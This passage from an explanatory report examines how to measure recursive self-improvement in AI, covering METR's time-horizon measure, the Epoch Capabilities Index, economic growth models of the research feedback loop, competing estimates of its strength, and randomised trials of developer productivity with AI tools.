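# Measuring recursive self-improvement in AI: research speed-up, loop closure, transfer, bottlenecks and economic effects

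## What recursive self-improvement means and which quantities test it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. The idea is about sixty years old. For most of that time people could only argue about it in principle, but now there is something to measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI systems already do significant parts of AI research, and that several leading laboratories report using AI to write most of their new code. It also finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. How much AI's contribution speeds up progress remains unclear, partly because the laboratories publish no systematic figures.

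The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

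### Four claims under one name

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note for METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list some of these meanings. Some people count any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement with no people involved. Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening depends on the definition. It is happening if the term covers any system that contributes to its own improvement, as it does for Sarma and colleagues. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human intervention, and nobody has disclosed a case of that.

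Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term for this reason and define four narrower ones:

1. Feedback loops: the outputs of a system today become its inputs tomorrow. AI helps with AI research. Most technologies arguably do something of the sort.
2. Automatability of research: AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. People might keep the jobs anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption.
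3. Self-sustaining acceleration: AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities faster and faster, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (compute is computing power).
4. Intelligence explosion: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Good infers an intelligence explosion directly from the claim that machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow, because ideas can become harder to find and some other input can run short.

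Once AI research is fully automated, progress can either speed up or slow down. Suppose a laboratory replaces every researcher with an AI system that does the same work at the same price. At first, research continues at the same speed. Now suppose the next doubling in the quality of the algorithms takes three times as much research effort as the last one. If the successor model supplies only twice the effort, that doubling takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows down even though no humans are involved. If the successor supplies four times the effort, the doubling takes three quarters as long, so progress speeds up.

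Acceleration doesn't require full automation. The definition rules out *growth* in human input, so a laboratory with a constant staff could meet it while people still did part of the work. Acceleration also doesn't have to end in an explosion. If the growth rate climbs from 50 per cent a year towards a ceiling of 65 per cent, growth is accelerating, but capability stays finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI speeds up one part of model training until another part, which it cannot improve, limits the whole process.

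### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory's researchers use its new model to write code, find bugs and suggest what to try next, so the same team runs more experiments in a week. A few of these experiments reveal a better way to train models. The laboratory uses this method to train its next model, which is stronger than the old method would have made it. The researchers then use the stronger model to help develop the next training method.

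The discovery improves algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. One way to track this is to measure the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

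Compute enters the loop in three places, and a shortage in any of them has a different effect.

- Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a model for release.
- Experiment compute goes into trying out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research and development compute this way in 2024, and only 10 per cent on final training runs.
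- Inference compute, for the purposes of the loop, runs the models that do research work. Laboratories publish almost nothing on its share of their spending, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

More inference compute provides more AI labour, but a shortage of experiment compute may still delay that labour's work. Even a very good new recipe may need a larger training run before its benefits appear.

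Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If a laboratory gets 10 per cent more experiment compute, changes nothing else, and then finds improvements 4 per cent faster, the elasticity is about 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, doubling experiment compute speeds up discovery by 32 per cent.

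Along a chain, elasticities multiply. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent, then the round trip yields 0.4 per cent. A link close to zero therefore ruins the loop however strong the other links are. (Self-sustaining acceleration requires this product, plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, to exceed one.)

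The laboratory also sells its model. Money from customers, and from investors who expect more customers, buys chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say "output" in this loop can mean either the revenue of a single AI company or the output of a whole economy. If it means company revenue, they think the loop is clearly running already. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the one inside the laboratory.

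The inner circuit can accelerate without the outer one because it needs only narrow capabilities, those useful for optimising AI algorithms, while revenue and output depend on broad ones. If an AI system became superb at cutting the cost of a training run but hardly improved at running a warehouse or a law practice, algorithmic efficiency would accelerate but the economy would not. Cunningham and colleagues concede that separating narrow from broad capabilities so cleanly is a strong simplification, since narrow gains might spill over, especially into other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software.

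Five measurable quantities sit on this chain.

| Quantity | Place on the chain | A finding that would count against the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | From the model to the output of the research team | Teams with AI complete little more research than the same teams without it |
| Loop closure | The whole cycle, from idea to trained successor | The steps that set the pace still wait for people |
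| Transfer | From narrow capabilities to broad ones | Scores rise on tasks with automatic marking and hardly at all on messier work |
| Bottlenecks | The scarcest input: people, data or one of the three kinds of compute | Extra AI labour brings no extra discoveries |
| Diffusion | From the model to firms' production | Capability climbs while output and productivity keep to their old trend |

Some of these findings would weaken only part of the thesis. Weak diffusion of AI through the economy would not affect acceleration inside the laboratories as long as investors kept funding them, whereas a hard bottleneck in experiment compute would limit the inner loop even if AI made every researcher far more productive.

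### What the time horizon measures

Capability has no natural unit, so METR measures it by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the task's length, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

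log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the agent's ability and β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50 per cent the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, by a factor of about five if β happens to be 0.6.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,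 and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs more time than an experienced employee would.

Doublings are the natural unit of progress on this scale, but some are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The choice of tasks matters even more. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

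METR's current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, according to a notice METR added to its chart on 8 May 2026 along with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The limit appears to hold, since the notice was still there on 2 September and Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, treat the May entry as the end of the plot.

The reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) described the current suite as having 228 tasks, 31 of which take 8 hours or more. A model that solves most of these long tasks leaves few failures from which to estimate its 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had no valid human timing for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a March analysis, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noise in the lengths might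 reduce the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

### What a point on the capabilities index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum, at the price of a less intuitive unit. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and rests on a method by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their problem was that a benchmark often stops separating the best models within months, and that old and new models often have no benchmark in common. Examiners face something similar when pupils sit different papers, and Ho and colleagues adapted the examiners' statistics. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

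expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks on a shared scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. They did not use release dates or compute in the fit, so they did not assume the steady rise in capability they found over time.

The ECI scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. How much one point changes a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but near that level an extra ECI point adds about 2 percentage points to the expected score on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI.

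Other comparisons also show how large a point on the index is. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope, taken across models, of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so one point corresponds to about 17 per cent more compute and a doubling of compute to about 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

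Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. This makes the index convenient for detecting a change of pace, because the ratio of two slopes is the same wherever the zero lies and however large a point is. But the ratio is meaningful only if the scale is linear, and that linearity comes from the statistical model and can't be checked against a physical quantity.

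A single capability score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train towards particular benchmarks and publish only their favourable results. Epoch's own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective publication more than that of training towards benchmarks.

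Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same statistics applied to a mix of internal and external benchmarks. Outsiders cannot rerun the internal ones. METR relied on the AECI in November 2026 when it found that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues would expect a narrow acceleration to appear first on such tasks, so a steep rise in the AECI is weak evidence about broad capabilities.

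## What growth models say must be measured

To work out how strong the feedback has to be, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, with no AI in it. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is a stock of past discoveries. New discoveries add to it at a rate Ȧ, which depends on research labour, L, and on the stock itself:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

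Here λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more people work at the same time, and 1 − β measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries can speed up new ones, because researchers build on them, or slow them down, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency grows exponentially if a one per cent gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by exactly one per cent. If the rate of discovery rises by less than that, growth slows, and only a growing research staff can keep it steady. If it rises by more, growth speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that put the rise well below one per cent in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. It is also below one per cent for software and AI algorithms if only this path from efficiency to discovery is counted.

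AI adds a second path, which runs from algorithmic efficiency through a more capable model back to discovery. The two paths add up, so self-sustaining acceleration requires

(direct effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of capability on Ȧ × effect of A on capability) > 1

If the direct effect is 0.4, for example, the path through the model has to contribute more than 0.6.

### The condition in measurable terms

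Nobody can read these effects off published data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore bundle human researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into a product:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The product is the strength of the loop. It exceeds one when a doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to enough extra research that the next doubling takes less time than the last.

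The bundling assumes that all research inputs act on the existing stock of ideas in the same way, so that the history of human research predicts what AI research will achieve. If AI agents turn out to be good mainly at finding easy improvements, this assumption overstates the strength of the loop.

When progress is steady, growth in research effort offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is 1. If effort has to grow ninefold for efficiency to triple, the return is 0.5. This formula works only while progress is steady, so it would become unreliable just as AI began to change the pace of progress.

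Estimates of efficiency growth differ a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list threefold a year for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for all stages of training together. To measure the growth of research effort, they need the growth rate of each input, weighted by its share of spending. These weights make sense if laboratories divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each input brings the same progress. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but the spending shares are mostly unknown.

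How strongly research effort responds to AI capability is the hardest factor to measure. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, but this factor depends on the difference between a better model and a slightly worse one. A team could be four times as productive with AI as without it and still gain nothing from the latest upgrade. The ideal evidence would be a randomised trial that gives some research teams a stronger model than others and compares what they discover.

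The factor can also be estimated indirectly, from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes to inference multiplied by γ, which measures how well better AI substitutes for more AI. Older studies suggest a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point, which makes a one-point gain equivalent to roughly 15 to 35 per cent more inference compute.

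The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is the best measured. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute, so they reuse the compute slope of 6.5, or about 4.5 ECI points per doubling.

That assumption may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) suggesting that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has enough compute to exploit them, so a loop that runs on fixed compute stalls. Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories had little reason to look for algorithms that do well on small budgets while budgets were growing, and might find them if compute stopped growing.

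### What the available numbers give

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. With a capability response of 6.5, the product exceeds one if each ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and with a return of 1 the next doubling needs twice the effort, so those 4.5 points must double research effort for the product to reach one.

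They then estimate how much effort each point has actually added, using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. For the recent end, they use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is self-reported.

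It is less clear that the loop is *far* below the threshold. The table shows how changing one input affects the result. The loop strengths and every row after the first are not in the paper, but come from simple arithmetic on its inputs.

| Assumption | Extra research effort per ECI point | Loop strength (threshold: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' inputs | 9% | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, at one third of research cost | 3% | 0.19 |
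| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 1.13 |

The labour row matters because people who report a fourfold uplift are probably thinking of their own work, and a laboratory's research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI multiplies the labour part by four and leaves the rest alone, research effort rises by the cube root of four, about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point. (This uses the same rule as before, that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity.)

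Tenfold growth in efficiency would put the loop above the threshold, but only if research effort still grew threefold. The threefold figure is doubtful for recent years. For instance, the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding inference rose a hundredfold, which implies that effort has been growing faster and that the return is therefore lower. If the fourfold gain applies only to labour, even tenfold growth in efficiency leaves the loop at about 0.4.

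The last row shows the weakness of an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect each step in capability to add more research than the one before. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop could therefore be above the threshold now even if its average since early 2025 is still below it.

When research output doubles from one model to the next, the loop passes the threshold only if the two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. If AI helps only with labour, and labour is a third of the cost, the labour gain over 4.5 points would have to be eightfold to reach the threshold.

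The spending route is even more demanding. With γ at 0.3, a laboratory would have to put about half of its research spending into inference to reach 15 per cent per point. With γ at 0.15, even all of it would barely be enough. But the γ values come from two separate studies with different tasks and older models, so this does not prove that the threshold is out of reach.

In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

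### Naam's lower estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much weaker. In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 from the fourfold uplift. With the other two factors unchanged, one ECI point would increase research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent.

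Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, describes the estimate as a tentative calibration and compares it with a figure from OpenAI. Per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relation is a power law, its exponent is about 0.1, and doubling experiments again would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

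Much of the disagreement is about what to count as research effort. The 9 per cent figure comes from applying what staff say about their own productivity to research as a whole, while Naam gives more weight to useful output. This difference is big enough to explain the gap, since the labour row of the table gives a loop about five times too weak, which is at the edge of his range. The spending route gives his whole range if inference makes up about 10 per cent of research spending.

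The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure, because a researcher with good AI help might run the same number but choose them better, or might have more ideas than the available compute can test. In the second case, the count mostly reflects the supply of compute.

Naam also argues that the returns to running more agents in parallel look closer to logarithmic, with every tenfold increase in agents adding the same fixed amount of output. In the calculation above, by contrast, each additional point of capability raises research effort by the same percentage. With logarithmic returns, if one tenfold increase in agents raises output from 1 unit to 2, a gain of 100 per cent, the next two raise it by only 50 and 33 per cent. If each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research, a loop that depends on adding agents must eventually fail, however strong it is today.

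Naam admits that the experiments behind this are few, and they concern the number of agents, not their quality. Cunningham and colleagues treat number and quality separately, and Naam's argument about parallel agents doesn't show that one much better researcher would hit the same limit. He thinks a runaway loop would take a conceptual breakthrough, and he doubts that large numbers of today's agents can supply one.

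### Why others expect fast acceleration

The best-known case for a stronger loop comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), compares the rate at which AI software improves with the growth in the number of researchers needed to keep it improving. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the return to research is probably above 1.

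That finding has a much larger effect in their model than in the calibration above, because their model covers the period after AI has taken over the research. Better software then lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory has twice as many researchers, and progress accelerates if that is more than enough to find the next doubling in the same time as the last one. The product of the two factors that link efficiency to research effort is then 1, against 0.56 today using the fourfold figure, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research.

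Forethought's result and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues can therefore both be right. The loop may be too weak now but strong enough once people are no longer needed. With a return of exactly 1, a fully automated laboratory would be on the threshold, and fairly small errors in the historical growth rates would determine which side it falls on. However, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a Noahpinion post that sums up the debate, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a strong enough loop through capability can outweigh this effect.

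Growth models' results also depend heavily on how much extra researchers speed up progress. Naam points out that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He contrasts that model, and a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with his data on parallel agents. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast at a given software level. This more than proportional gain is a strong assumption if the extra labour consists of copies of one model that tend to have the same ideas.

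*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives another argument against the assumption that number can always make up for quality. If it could, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do eventually limit progress.

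Suppose AI can do 80 per cent of the work in a research project, and people have to do the other 20 per cent. Even if the AI part takes no time, the project finishes only five times as fast. To go further, the laboratory needs a model that can do some of the remaining tasks. Measurements therefore have to cover which tasks AI cannot do, as well as how fast it does the tasks it already can.

Those who expect fast acceleration can answer that this remaining set is shrinking quickly. According to the post on Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and have many easy improvements left to find. In mathematics, models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report about Anthropic, goes further and says that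 a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. It also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the part of the argument that matters most for the extrapolation.

### Delay and rising difficulty

The models so far leave out the delay between a discovery and its use. A laboratory has to include the discovery in a training run, then test and deploy the resulting model before it can help anyone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a model around this delay. The model also has a threshold of one, which Burtsev describes as closely related to the condition found by Cunningham and colleagues.

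Burtsev measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. His central quantity is a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (closure × gain) / hardening

Gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. He calls it operational closure, and unlike loop closure, it allows people to take part. It can be high if staff quickly check and adopt what AI produces, and it is low for a fully autonomous system whose results fail evaluation. Hardening is the rate at which further improvement gets more difficult.

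If an improvement could raise research productivity by 3 units, half of that gain survives (a closure of 0.5), and hardening is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effect of any single improvement shrinks with each development cycle. If closure rises to 0.8, R is 1.2 and the effect grows. In this example, the laboratory crosses the threshold of R = 1 by making better use of what AI already produces, without its models becoming more intelligent.

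The delay between a discovery and the deployment of a successor that uses it does not affect whether R exceeds one, but it limits how fast improvement can proceed. Burtsev finds that when research throughput is very high, the effect of an improvement grows at a rate of at most ln(R) divided by the delay. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least about ten months to double. With a delay of three months, it takes at least about five. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips cannot push growth past this limit unless it also shortens the delay.

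In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reaches the related conclusion that capability can go to infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. If generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and kept halving, infinitely many would fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite too. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks researchers have neglected this middle case.

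In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty can also end an acceleration that has already started, so a loop above the threshold today may not stay there. Progress within one research approach becomes harder as capability x nears a limit, set at 1, with hardening equal to 2 / (1 − x). If the realised gain stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 but falls to the threshold of 1 when the laboratory is a third of the way to the limit, where hardening has reached 3. These numbers are only illustrative. A new architecture could move the limit and start the process again.

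Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at one laboratory leads to further improvement 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at a rival, and the same holds in the other direction. The combined figure is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 even though neither laboratory passes it alone. Measurements inside a single company could miss this.

### Why a lasting doubling of pace falls short

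METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic gives these thresholds some practical importance. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess is twofold, though it could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

A feedback loop with half the strength needed for a runaway process would double the pace of progress, so a doubling alone does not prove that the process is runaway. Suppose that growth in staff, chips and data would bring one unit of progress a month without help from AI. With a loop strength of 0.5, that unit makes another half unit possible, the half makes a quarter possible, and so on. The total approaches two units a month and stays there. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − s) as long as s is below one. This assumes that the elasticities stay constant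 and that outside inputs keep growing as before.

By this formula, speed-ups of 1.3-fold and threefold correspond to loop strengths of about 0.23 and 0.67. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, the loop strength is about 0.44. Anthropic's warning line, two years of progress in one, is a full doubling, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.5.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues when outside inputs stop growing. At half strength, progress would slow down. With a direct effect of 0.4 and a return to research of 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take nearly a quarter longer than the one before. Above full strength, each doubling would take less time than the last, even with the same staff and chips. Laboratories are unlikely to freeze their inputs to test this, so the practical sign to look for is a pace of progress that keeps rising from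 one model generation to the next while inputs grow no faster than before.

Whether the doubling lasts also matters. In the Jones model, a single jump in research effort gives only a temporary boost, because the laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner. If effort doubles once, with the same numbers as before, discoveries at first come about 50 per cent faster, but more than half of this extra speed disappears within a year. To keep the pace at twice its old level for several years, uplift must keep growing. A confirmed doubling that lasted several years and was caused mainly by AI would be hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate, because a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 raises the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent.

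The observed speed-up has other possible explanations. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected a year or more of rapid progress from AI coding tools but no fast takeoff. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe could produce such a boost. If two necessary parts of training each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising until someone improves the other part.

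*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but staff, data or experiment compute could still be factors. Because the measured doubling applies to well-specified tasks, training aimed at such tasks could also explain part of it.

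These accounts can be partly true at the same time. They differ in what they predict for the five measurable quantities:

| Quantity | Self-sustaining loop | One-off speed-up | More inputs | Benchmark targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | Keeps growing, with research output at least doubling every 4.5 ECI points if the return to research is 1 | Jumps when laboratories adopt good coding agents, then levels off | Small; output rises with staff and compute | Large on tasks with automatic marking, small on whole projects |
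| Loop closure | AI takes over the steps that set the pace, including the choice of experiments | Rises in coding, then stalls at steps that need judgement | Little change needed | High for tuning a model against a score, low elsewhere |
| Transfer | Gains carry over to new research problems; wider gains may come later | Gains carry over to some research tasks and stop at others | Larger models improve on most kinds of task | Gains shrink on unfamiliar or messier tasks |
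| Bottlenecks | Extra AI labour keeps bringing discoveries with compute held fixed | Extra AI labour soon brings little, as another input runs short | Progress slows when compute, staff or data grow more slowly | Progress depends on the supply of practice tasks and reliable marking |
| Diffusion | Can lag, since the loop inside the laboratory doesn't need it | Output and productivity rise to a higher level, then return to their usual growth | Output rises with capability in about the old proportion | Scores rise much faster than output and productivity |

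## Experiments and field studies of developers who use AI

Measuring research uplift means comparing people who have AI with the same people without it, but nobody can observe both at once. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with an AI tool doesn't know how long it would have taken by hand. Comparing her with a colleague who avoids AI doesn't help much, because the two probably differ in skill and in the tasks they choose. Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin flip decides whether she may use AI on each task, the tasks with and without AI will be alike on average, so a difference in time too large to be chance can be attributed to AI.

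Results also depend on what the experimenters count. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 6 to 46 per cent. But people can complete more tasks by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by defining each task before anyone knew whether the developer could use AI on it.

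### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose other tools or none. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

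Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with the economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and the machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

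The developers predicted reasonably well which jobs would take long (the correlation with the actual times was about 0.6), so their error was specific to AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI output was unreliable, and the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Several of these apply much less to a small new project, and the paper warns against generalising to other settings.

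In the trial, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work on jobs with AI, even though the tools slowed them down. This matters for reading the larger studies below, because measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large gain.

The 19 per cent slowdown is out of date, because the models involved are far behind current ones. It also has little effect on the estimated strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI made no difference to engineers' productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replacing that assumption with a 19 per cent slowdown raises their estimate from about 9 to about 10 per cent more research effort per ECI point. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured matters much more, because the fourfold uplift at the other end of the calculation is staff's own estimate of the effect on their work.

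### Why the follow-up trial underestimates AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. The estimated cut for the new recruits was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase, so both intervals include zero.

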